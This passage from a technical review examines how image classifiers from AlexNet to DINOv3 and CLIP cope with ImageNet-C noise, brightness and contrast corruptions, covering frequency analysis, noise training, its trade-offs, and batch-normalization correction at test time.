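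The SSIM values are hard to believe. In a smooth area such as a clear sky, $v$ and $w$ are close to zero and strong noise makes $v'$ about 0.1, so SSIM falls to about 0.01 and the damage should be close to 1. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. Gaussian blur scores 0.032 at 20.8 dB in the table for ImageNet-C's corruptions, but 0.393 at 21.3 dB in the table for the image-quality suite. The two tables may use different SSIM settings. PSNR is the safer measure here because it closely matches the noise formulas.

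### From AlexNet to ResNeXt

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks dating from 2012 to about 2017. These networks are now mainly of historical interest, but they have a full set of results for each corruption. The next table converts their CEs into average error rates in per cent. "BN" stands for batch normalization.

| Network | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
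| AlexNet | 43.5 | 57 | 85 | 89 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 42 | 73 | 86 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 38 | 68 | 79 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 25.8 | 34 | 63 | 73 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 39 | 67 | 77 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 32 | 61 | 71 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell by 20 points. Error under Gaussian noise fell by 18, so better clean accuracy explains all of that improvement, and noise added slightly more error to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet. Under brightness and contrast changes, error fell by 24 or 25 points, about 5 more than clean error, so ResNet-50 also lost less accuracy when the lighting changed.

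Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from ResNet-50's average relative CE of 105 that robustness in itself barely changed over these years. That average combines a real improvement under lighting changes with no improvement under noise. The result also depends on subtracting the clean error. ResNet-50 kept a larger share of its clean accuracy than AlexNet did under all three corruptions: 38% against 20% under Gaussian noise, 52% against 26% under contrast and 89% against 77% under brightness.

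Accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of performance under noise. VGG-11's error rate was 12.5 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images but only about 3 points lower under Gaussian noise. VGG-19 beat ResNet-18 on clean images but did slightly worse on noisy ones.

Later designs were more robust to corruption than their clean error alone would suggest. ResNeXt-50, which processes features along many parallel paths, had a clean error only 1 point below ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 68.2 instead of 76.7 and its average relative CE was 88.6. The larger ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2 and an average relative CE of 80.1. DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, had a higher clean error than ResNet-50, at 25.6%, but a lower mCE, at 73.4. DenseNets were more robust to noise in particular, as were Multigrid networks, which process an image at several scales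 at once. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that the coarse scales help Multigrid networks suppress pixel noise.

Noise and lighting also differ in their effects when the changes are very faint. On ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark of slightly altered frames, Gaussian noise too faint to trouble a person changed ResNet-50's prediction in about 14% of frames, compared with 17% for shot noise and 3% for brightness. The noise and brightness sequences follow different rules, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

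### Transformers and large pretrained models

Most of the strongest recent image models are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence. Developers usually pretrain them on far more images than ImageNet contains. CLIP learns from captioned images and can then classify an image by comparing it with the class names, without training on ImageNet's labels.

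Two papers on adapting CLIP to test images include its accuracy on each corruption before adaptation. The next table gives these accuracies in per cent. The first row comes from *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), and the second, for a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, comes from *Mint* (2025).

| Benchmark | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Contrast | Brightness | All 15 |
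|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 13.0 | 14.4 | 13.7 | 17.6 | 55.0 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 35.5 | 40.0 | 43.2 | 64.5 | 81.4 | 59.0 |

On ImageNet-C, CLIP gets four times as many images right under brightness as under Gaussian noise. Reduced contrast does almost as much damage as noise there, but much less on CIFAR-10-C. The corruption settings may explain this difference if the figures are for severity level 5, as is common, because that level keeps 5% of the contrast in ImageNet-C and 15% in CIFAR-10-C. The results on the two benchmarks are not otherwise comparable, since CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

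The larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP in *Mint* does better, scoring 27.4% under Gaussian noise, 29.4% under shot noise, 28.7% under impulse noise and 35.1% under contrast, and averaging 39.6% over all of ImageNet-C. ResNet-50's scores are almost identical, at 29% under Gaussian noise and 39% overall, but they are averages over five severity levels. If CLIP's scores are for level 5 alone, CLIP is considerably more robust than this comparison suggests.

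CLIP loses much more accuracy to noise than to brightness, which suggests that training on web images with similar corruptions is not enough to make a model robust. *LAION-C* argues that models trained on web images have already seen ImageNet-C's corruptions, and it finds web pictures that resemble both the noise corruptions and the others.

The same paper describes scores on ImageNet-C as close to saturation. This seems hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 13%, but the paper tests different models and averages over the corruptions. Many of these models were pretrained on web images and then trained further on ImageNet's labels. Their average accuracy stays near or above 60% as severity rises, but such an average can remain high even if noise at level 5 is still a serious problem.

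#### How much is better accuracy, and how much is robustness

*DINOv3* (2025) compares large models using the same procedure. DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2 are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without labels or captions. The researchers freeze each network, train a single linear layer on its output with clean ImageNet images, and test the combination on ImageNet-C. Lower is better in both columns of the next table.

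| Model | Learns from | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (7 billion parameters) | Images | 11.6 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | Images and text | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 12.7 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 10.9 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO (7 billion parameters) | Images | 14.1 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP (18 billion parameters) | Images and text | 12.1 | 33.0 |

PEcore and SigLIP 2 have nearly the same clean error, but their ImageNet-C scores are more than 7 points apart, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness among these models. Size doesn't explain the ranking either. EVA-CLIP is the largest model and has the worst score, and Web-DINO is as large as DINOv3 but scores 11.6 points worse. The differences must come mostly from the models' training methods and training images.

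DINOv3's ImageNet-C score of 19.6% could be an mCE or a plain average error. If it is an mCE, multiplying it by AlexNet's average error of 79% gives an average error of about 15 or 16%. ResNet-50's average error is 61%, so DINOv3 improves on it by about 45 points if the score is an mCE and 41 if it is a plain error. Lower clean error accounts for 12 of those points. The rest, more than two thirds of the improvement in either case, comes from a smaller decline under corruption. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, by contrast, nearly all of the gain came from better clean accuracy.

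The average also puts an upper limit on DINOv3's error on noise. If the 12 other corruptions did no damage, its error on each would be the clean 11.6%, and noise would account for everything above that. The average error over the three noises would then be about 32% if the score is an mCE, and about 52% if it is a plain error. Since the other corruptions surely do some harm, the true figure must be lower. ResNet-50's error over the same three noises is 74%, so DINOv3 is substantially better on noise too, although the average can't show whether noise is still its weakest point.

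The comparison with ResNet-50 is not entirely fair because the DINOv3 evaluation uses images 448 or 512 pixels wide, while ResNet-50 normally takes 224. The larger size could change the results for noise, whether the researchers enlarged the stored ImageNet-C files or added fresh noise. It would matter much less for brightness and contrast.

### People and networks

Hendrycks and Dietterich called the classifiers of their time "decidedly subhuman" because the relative CE had hardly improved since AlexNet. They compared the networks with AlexNet, not with people, so their claim relies partly on earlier experiments, two of which used noise. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance under Visual Distortions*, tested people and convolutional networks on images with Gaussian noise and blur. People did better, even after the networks had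 extra training on those distortions.

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) included noisy images in *Comparing Deep Neural Networks against Humans* and found that people and networks made different patterns of errors. A 2018 follow-up, which Chen, Wen and colleagues describe in *VITA*, shows how poorly training on one corruption carries over to another. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform noise, although people can't tell the two apart.

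By 2025 the best models had caught up with humans on at least some distortions. For *LAION-C*, 19 university students classified distorted ImageNet pictures in a dark laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, boat or chair. The researchers compared the students' 11,400 answers with the results of 58 vision models.

One of the six distortions, the "luminance checkerboard", alters lighting. It divides a picture into a grid and makes neighbouring cells much lighter or darker than each other. The best model did far better on it than the best human observer. A large CLIP-trained transformer classified 88% of these pictures correctly without any training on the distortion, compared with 25% when patches of other images covered parts of the object. The checkerboard was the mildest of the six distortions for that model,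 just as brightness is the mildest lighting or noise corruption for the networks tested on ImageNet-C.

On the three distortions that break up edges and textures, the best people and the best models did about equally well, and people beat every model on the most severe version of one of them. The results show that models no longer do worse than people on unfamiliar distortions in general. But none of the six distortions was pixel noise or a uniform loss of contrast, so the experiment does not show whether models now match people on the grainy images from the 2017 experiments.

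The students had little time to look and answer, whereas a model always processes the whole picture. The models had also trained on ImageNet's own categories. But the comparison favours the students by taking the best person separately for each distortion and severity level. With only 600 answers per student on average, a high score in one condition may be partly luck.

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that people and models fail on the same pictures. *LAION-C* measures this with error consistency,

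$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e},$$

where $o$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. The values between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. If a person and a model are each right 80% of the time, chance alone would make them agree on 68% of pictures, and a $\kappa$ of 0.4 raises that to only 81%.

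## Fine grain against broad shading, and training with noise

ImageNet-C's brightness corruption changes pixel values more than its Gaussian noise does, yet ResNet-50 makes less than half as many mistakes under brightness as under noise. One explanation is that the two corruptions affect different spatial frequencies, with noise altering fine detail and brightness mostly altering broad shading.

A row of four pixels can illustrate the difference between fine grain and broad shading. In this example, the row crosses a painted wall that gets darker away from a lamp, and the pixel values are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The Fourier transform splits the row into four fixed patterns. One is flat, with all four pixels equal. Two are slow patterns that rise and fall once across the row, one shifted by a pixel from the other. The fourth is fast and alternates from pixel to pixel. The energy of a pattern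 is its squared strength, and the energies add up to the sum of the squared pixel values. The table gives the energy of the wall and of three changes to it (for noise, the average over many draws).

| Pattern | The wall | Noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.1 brighter | Half the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.69 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Slow (both) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Fast | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0025 |

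The noise and the brightening have the same total energy, 0.04, and therefore the same PSNR. But independent noise adds the same energy, $\sigma^2$, to each of the four patterns, so it is as strong as the wall in the fast pattern and negligible compared with the wall in the flat one. Brightening affects only the flat pattern. Halving the contrast halves every pattern except the flat one, so most of that change is slow because most of the wall's shading is slow.

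Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so noise hides fine detail first. This harms networks because they use that detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on filtered pictures. A network got more than 30% right when only blobs of colour were left, and about 50% right when only the finest detail was left, which people can hardly see. Ordinary training gives a network no reason to avoid such detail, since it is as useful on clean test images as on the training images.

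### Testing one frequency at a time

To find out which frequencies matter, Yin and colleagues add a single wave to each test image:

$$x' = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a wave pattern of one frequency and direction, scaled to length 1, $v$ sets its strength and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. They measure the error for each wave separately and plot the results as a heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

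An ordinary ResNet-50 tolerated only the lowest frequencies. The ImageNet test used $v = 15.7$, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.07 per channel in a 224-pixel image, slightly less than level 1 Gaussian noise. Some of these waves still reduced accuracy to below 30%. At $v = 24$, or about 0.11, some reduced it to below 10%, although a person could still recognise the objects. Random grain of the same strength reduces accuracy much less, presumably because its energy is spread over thousands of waves. The heat map therefore shows which frequencies a network is sensitive to, but is a poor predictor of its accuracy under noise.

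Yin and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks on random noise limited to a band of frequencies. They compared an ordinary network with one trained on images with Gaussian noise and one trained on adversarial examples. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but they did far better than it at high frequencies.

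### What noise training costs

Adding noise to the training images makes fine detail unreliable, so a network should learn to depend on coarser features. If the frequency account is right, this training should help against noise but lower accuracy on coarse corruptions. Ford and colleagues had already found this pattern, and Yin and colleagues tried to explain it. The next table shows their accuracies in per cent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with freshly generated corruptions. Each accuracy on a corruption is averaged over the five levels. A low-pass filter removes fine detail before the image reaches the network, and a high-pass filter removes broad shading.

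| Network | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | Fog | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 69.8 | 44.5 | 57.2 | 44.9 |
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 74.3 | 66.9 | 35.8 | 47.4 | 69.6 |
| With a low-pass filter | 70.8 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 40.3 | 49.0 |
| With a high-pass filter | 75.0 | 69.2 | 49.1 | 64.6 | 39.8 |
| Trained with AutoAugment | 77.3 | 74.1 | 56.6 | 65.3 | 58.0 |

Noise training gains 25 points under Gaussian noise but loses 9 under contrast and 10 under fog. The two filters are better evidence for the frequency account because they produce the same trade-off without noise in training. The low-pass filter helps against noise and hurts under contrast and fog, while the high-pass filter hurts under noise and beats the ordinary network on contrast and fog.

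Brightness fits this pattern less well. It is about as low-frequency as a corruption can be, yet noise training lowers accuracy on it by only 3 points, and accuracy on clean images also falls by 2. In Ford and colleagues' experiment with Inception v3, noise training left accuracy under brightness almost unchanged (68.6% before, 68.8% after). So low frequency alone can't explain why noise-trained networks lose accuracy on some corruptions.

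A likelier explanation is that noise training teaches a network to disregard faint detail. Reduced contrast and fog make all detail faint, whereas brightening mostly preserves the differences between pixels until they clip. Ford and colleagues' results for each contrast level fit this explanation, although they did not test it directly:

| Share of contrast kept | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
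| Ordinary Inception v3 (% correct) | 68.2 | 63.4 | 53.9 | 30.7 | 9.7 |
| Noise-trained Inception v3 (% correct) | 66.5 | 60.6 | 47.6 | 17.3 | 2.8 |

The noise-trained network is nearly as accurate as the ordinary one when 40% of the contrast remains, but gets less than a third as many images right when 5% remains. The gap is much larger on CIFAR-10-C. At level 5, which keeps 15% of the contrast, the ordinary network got 85.7% right and one trained with noise up to $\sigma = 0.1$ got 19.4%. Guessing would give 10%.

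The drawback of training with noise mostly disappears on ImageNet-C's stored JPEG files. On these files, the noise-trained Inception v3 was slightly ahead at the three mildest contrast levels and 3 points behind at level 4. Under level 5 fog, its deficit shrank from 11 points to 3. Most of its advantage under noise disappeared too, so results on the stored files understate both the drawback and the benefit of training with noise.

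Yin and colleagues also tried to protect a network against fog by training on coarse noise. They added random noise with the same energy as fog at every frequency to CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracy under level 5 fog fell from 74% to 46%, even though the network had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies. Loss of contrast may also matter, because fog veils the object in a way that added noise does not.

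AutoAugment, in the last row of the first table, avoids the trade-off. It applies a varied mixture of image operations, originally chosen to improve clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, which would have overlapped with the test, and it still improved the results in every column. Its gain under noise was about half that of noise training.

### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

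Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest adversarial example, $d = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, follows from the geometry of a linear classifier. Such a classifier has a flat decision boundary and makes a mistake when noise pushes the image across it. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this part is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. It exceeds the distance $d$ with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$. Setting this probability equal to the error rate $\mu$ and solving for $d$ gives the formula.

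The total length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ values, so as images get larger, a typical noisy copy lies further from the original relative to the nearest error. At a 1% error rate, the noisy copy is about 24 times as far from the original as the nearest error for a CIFAR-10 image, and nearly 170 times as far for a colour image 224 pixels wide.

For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of copies with noise of $\sigma = 0.08$ were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.25 from the photograph, and an attack found one at 0.19. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate, and it applies to one kind of mistake at a time.

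A second result in the paper holds whatever the shape of the error region. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if $\mu$ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a misclassified image. This theorem bounds the distance from the noisy copies, so the claim about the clean original still depends on the boundary being roughly flat, which Ford and colleagues observed in most of their networks but did not prove.

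They also found an exception, a network trained on adversarial examples of handwritten digits. It resisted small adversarial changes but was less accurate than an ordinary network under Gaussian noise (78.2% against 96.9%). It had apparently learned to force each pixel to black or white, a highly nonlinear operation.

Researchers dispute how far adversarial training helps against corruptions and how far noise training helps against adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise from 59% to 83% but lowered it under the contrast corruption from 92% to 77%. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested an adversarially trained network on full ImageNet and found severe losses on some corruptions. Their noise-trained network became slightly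 more robust to adversarial attacks. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) also supports using noise against attacks. It combines Gaussian noise on the training images with noise injected into the network, and the combination resists attacks better than either does alone.

Adversarial changes can be broad as well as fine-grained. Yin and colleagues warn that removing high frequencies, for instance by JPEG compression, won't stop an attacker, who can look for errors at lower ones. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) supports this for transformers. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, four common attacks on three vision transformers caused errors mainly through low and middle frequencies.

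### From one noise to another

The case against noise training as a general remedy comes largely from Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They trained a version of ResNet-50 from scratch on 16 broad categories. It did better than people when trained and tested on uniform noise, but fell to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on uniform noise when trained on salt-and-pepper noise instead. Both noises are fine-grained, so under the frequency account, training on one should have helped at least somewhat with the other.

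However, the training noise was very strong. Geirhos and colleagues drew the share of corrupted pixels from eight settings between 0 and 95%, averaging 44%, while ImageNet-C's impulse noise corrupts at most 27% of values. They also added uniform noise only to greyscale pictures reduced to 30% of their original contrast. Unless the salt-and-pepper pictures were also greyscale and reduced to the same contrast, the test changed colour or contrast as well as the type of noise.

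Rusak and colleagues obtained much better transfer with milder noise and a different procedure. They started from a trained ResNet-50, added noise to only half of the images in each batch and treated the strength of the noise as a setting to tune. The best single value was about $\sigma = 0.5$. They also tried learned noise, in a method called adversarial noise training (ANT). A small network $g_\phi$ generates noise $\delta$ to confuse the classifier $f_\theta$, which trains against it:

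$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\right], \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon,$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $\epsilon$ fixes the noise's total size. The generator treats every pixel independently, so it can change the distribution of the values but can't draw shapes. The classifier also keeps practising on noise from earlier generators so that it doesn't forget them.

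The next table shows accuracies in per cent from the short version of the paper, *Increasing the Robustness of DNNs Against Image Corruptions* (2020). The third column is calculated from the averages with and without the noise corruptions, so it is accurate only to about half a percentage point.

| Training | Clean | Three noises | Other 12 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 27 | 42.3 |
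| Speckle noise | 75.8 | 54 | 44.5 |
| Gaussian, the five ImageNet-C strengths | 76.1 | 65 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 75.9 | 59 | 47.1 |
| Learned noise (ANT) | 76.0 | 65 | 47.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 40 | 50.4 |

Training on speckle noise, which is not one of the 15 test corruptions, doubled accuracy on the three test noises and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Training on one type of noise can therefore improve accuracy on others, and the failure to transfer in 2018 was probably a result of the training conditions.

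JPEG compression alone probably can't explain why Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network did poorly on stored JPEGs. Rusak and colleagues probably used the stored files too, since ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy here matches its published score on them. If so, noise training gained about 32 points under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise on the same kind of files where Ford and colleagues' Inception v3 had gained 3 to 5. Rusak and colleagues point to the different architecture, training from scratch and the lack of untouched images in each batch. Enlarged images may also have contributed.

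The gain of up to 5 points on the other 12 corruptions is an average, which can hide worse performance on contrast. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet results, noise training barely changed the average over the nine corruptions other than noise (53.5% before, 53.7% after), because gains on blur, pixelation and JPEG damage offset losses on contrast and fog.

### Does training just resemble the test?

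Another objection is that a method may do well on ImageNet-C because its training images look like the corrupted test images. The benchmark's rules discourage training on the corruptions themselves, but a different operation can have much the same effect. For example, solarizing a picture adds bright pixels, as impulse noise does.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed a measure of this resemblance. They take an image operation $t$, apply it to many images and record the average change in the last hidden layer, $h$, of a trained network:

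$$F(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x)) - h(x)\big].$$

The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\ \big\|F(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[F(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the scheme's operations and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. The minimum matters because a network needs only a few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error under impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

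Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic operations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error (a rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness, one of the two main lighting corruptions, was an exception. They suspect that it varies too much from one image to another for their measure to capture it.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and built ImageNet-C-bar from the ten least like ImageNet-C's, at strengths that gave an ordinary ResNet-50 about the same error as ImageNet-C did. The table shows by how many percentage points each method lowers the ordinary network's error. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images.

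| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Learned noise (ANT) | 9.3 | 3.8 |

On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses most of its benefit, while broader methods keep more of theirs. Five models whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation, including a vision transformer, showed no consistent decline, so greater difficulty alone does not explain the losses.

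The objection about the size of the gains is correct, but every method in the table still beats the baseline. The results also depend on which new corruptions the benchmark includes. Without two of the ten, a blue-noise corruption and a checkerboard that covers parts of the picture, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score almost the same as the ordinary network.

The separate results suggest that frequency matters as well as resemblance. ANT cut the error on blue noise, which is strongest at high frequencies, from 68.6% to 35.8%. It raised the error on brown noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, from 37.5% to 41.0%, and on plasma noise, which looks like soft clouds, from 71.7% to 75.5%. The distance measure places all three far from ImageNet-C, but noise training helped only with blue noise, the fine-grained one. Mintun and colleagues think the measure may overstate the distance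 for blue noise, which resembles impulse noise. ANT used its own pretrained network with different training settings, so small differences from the baseline mean little, but Patch Gaussian's errors moved in the same directions.

### Transformers and large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity from the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input, and found that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. The heat map of an ordinary ResNet-50 therefore can't be assumed to hold for other models.

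Vision-language models show the same dependence on frequency. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how sensitive two InternVL 3 models are to patterns of different frequencies, then adds noise to one frequency band at a time, keeping the root-mean-square change constant. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands to which the models were most sensitive. This supports the frequency account's main idea, that equal pixel changes can do unequal harm, but it doesn't imply that every model is most vulnerable at high frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) finds that vision-language models also change their answers when either low or high frequencies are removed.

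Fine detail matters less in some tasks. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), removing high frequencies had little effect on accuracy under fog, blur and elastic distortion for most datasets, but a larger effect for CIFAR-10 and a textile dataset. Much of the early evidence for the frequency account came from CIFAR-10 networks, which may have made reliance on fine detail look more common than it is.

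Changing how a transformer is trained can shift the frequencies it is vulnerable to without removing the vulnerability. *FastDINOv2* (2025) speeds up DINOv2 training with a first stage that emphasises coarse image content. The resulting model made fewer errors than the standard one under low-to-middle-frequency waves, but was more vulnerable in part of the middle-to-high range.

There is less evidence on noise training itself for transformers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tunes a transformer on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise. Accuracy improved on new noisy pictures, most of all after training on the strongest noise, but hardly changed on blurred ones. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, noise training had raised ResNet-50's accuracy under frosted-glass blur by 10 points, so transfer to blur may depend on the network, the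 training or the type of blur. The transformer's six test conditions were all noise or Gaussian blur, so they don't show whether noise training also lowers a transformer's accuracy under reduced contrast.

Some recent work adds the noise inside the model instead. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, corrupt the visual tokens, the vectors that carry image content into a language model. A selected token $z$ becomes

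$$\tilde{z} = (1-\tau)\,z + \tau\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\tau$ a random strength. The method adds this noise mainly to tokens from the most conspicuous parts of the image, and replaces some of the others with a blank token. The model then has to recover the clean features at an intermediate layer. Parikh and colleagues report smaller losses under noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions of the test images. Resemblance between training and test is a less obvious explanation here, since the model never trains on grainy pixels.

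## Shifted feature statistics, and correction at test time

Some remedies correct for corruption at test time instead of changing how the network is trained, as noise training does. They adjust either the features inside the network or the image itself.

Corrections to the features usually rely on batch normalization. A convolutional filter turns an image into a map of values $y$, and the batch-normalization layer after it computes

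$$z = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu_s}{\sigma_s} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out here.) During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. Afterwards the layer uses fixed values, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$, which it stored during training. If a corruption changes the mean or spread of $y$, the stored values no longer fit, and the later layers receive inputs in a range they never trained on. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argue that this mismatch explains most of the accuracy that networks lose on ImageNet-C.

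### Why normalization can undo a loss of contrast

ImageNet-C's contrast corruption turns each value $x$ of channel $k$ into $cx + (1-c)m_k$, where $m_k$ is the channel's mean. Suppose a filter has bias $b$ and its weights on channel $k$ add up to $W_k$. Convolution is linear, so the filter's output becomes

$$y' = c\,y + (1-c)\,\mu, \qquad \mu = b + \sum_k m_k W_k.$$

Apart from effects at the borders, $\mu$ is the mean of $y$ over the image. The feature map therefore loses contrast in exactly the same way as the picture did. Its mean stays at $\mu$ and its standard deviation falls from $\sigma$ to $c\sigma$. Normalizing with the image's own statistics gives

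$$\frac{y'-\mu}{c\,\sigma} = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

which is the clean result, so every later layer would behave as if nothing had happened.

A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour outputs 0.6 at an edge between 0.2 and 0.8. If its output on clean images has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the normalized response is 3. At level 5 of the contrast corruption, in a picture with a mean of 0.5, the edge runs from 0.485 to 0.515 and the filter outputs 0.03. Dividing by the stored standard deviation of 0.2 gives 0.15, which will have little effect on later layers. Dividing by the standard deviation on the corrupted images, 0.01, gives 3 again.

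Adding a constant to every channel would be even easier to correct, because it only shifts the mean of each feature map. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption is harder to correct because it multiplies different pixels by different factors and clips the highlights, and no normalization can restore clipped detail.

Rounding, padding and any JPEG compression also prevent exact recovery. At level 5, the normalization amplifies 8-bit rounding errors and any JPEG damage 20-fold. Convolution layers usually surround the image with zeros, which the corruption doesn't change, so the step from border to picture becomes up to 20 times larger relative to the picture's own detail. The strong responses along the border then inflate the measured spread.

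The most important obstacle is probably that batch normalization pools its statistics over a whole batch. The variance of a feature over a batch has two parts, the variance within images, $V_w$, and the variance between the images' means, $V_b$. Lower contrast shrinks only the first part:

$$V' = c^2 V_w + V_b.$$

If differences between images make up a fifth of the clean variance, the pooled standard deviation at level 5 falls only to 45% of its clean value, while the detail within each image falls to 5%. Normalization then restores that detail to only about 11% of its normal strength. At level 1, where 40% of the contrast remains, normalization restores it to about 70%. Re-estimating statistics over a batch should therefore repair mild losses of contrast much better than severe ones.

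### Why it can't remove noise

Noise adds variation of its own. If the noise in each value is independent with standard deviation $s$, and a filter has weights $w$, the variance of the filter's output rises from $\sigma^2$ to

$$\sigma^2 + s^2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Ignoring clipping, level 5 Gaussian noise ($s = 0.38$) adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.54 to the output of the neighbour-subtracting filter, which originally had a standard deviation of 0.2. Normalizing with the stored statistics gives the noise a standard deviation of 2.7 and the image detail a standard deviation of 1. Normalizing with the new statistics reduces these to 0.94 and 0.35. This brings the values back into a normal range, but the noise is still 2.7 times as strong as the detail.

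Correcting the range can still help. Most convolutional networks set negative responses to zero. Random noise on a blank wall averages zero before that step and about 0.4 times its standard deviation after it. Later layers therefore receive a shifted mean as well as the noise, and new statistics can remove the shift.

### Re-estimating the stored statistics

The repair that Schneider and colleagues tested needs no labels and no training. The network processes some corrupted images, measures the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ of each feature, and blends them with the stored values:

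$$\bar\mu = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_s + \alpha\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_s^2 + \alpha\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n}{N+n}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the new values, $n$ is the number of test images, and the stored values are weighted as if they came from $N$ images. Two other papers proposed much the same correction that year. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) developed it while studying why networks make overconfident mistakes, and *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) took it from research on adapting models to new kinds of data.

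Using statistics from all 50,000 images of each corruption and level lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2. Its average error fell from 73% to 58% on the three noises, from 54% to 44% on the weather group (which includes brightness), and from 54% to 42% on the digital group (which includes contrast). The correction also helped networks already trained for robustness, lowering mCE from 63.4 to 53.6 for one trained with learned noise (ANT) and from 65.3 to 51.0 for one trained with AugMix.

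Schneider and colleagues also used the shift to predict errors without labels. For a single feature, their squared distance between the old and new statistics is

$$\left(\frac{\mu_t-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}-1\right)^2.$$

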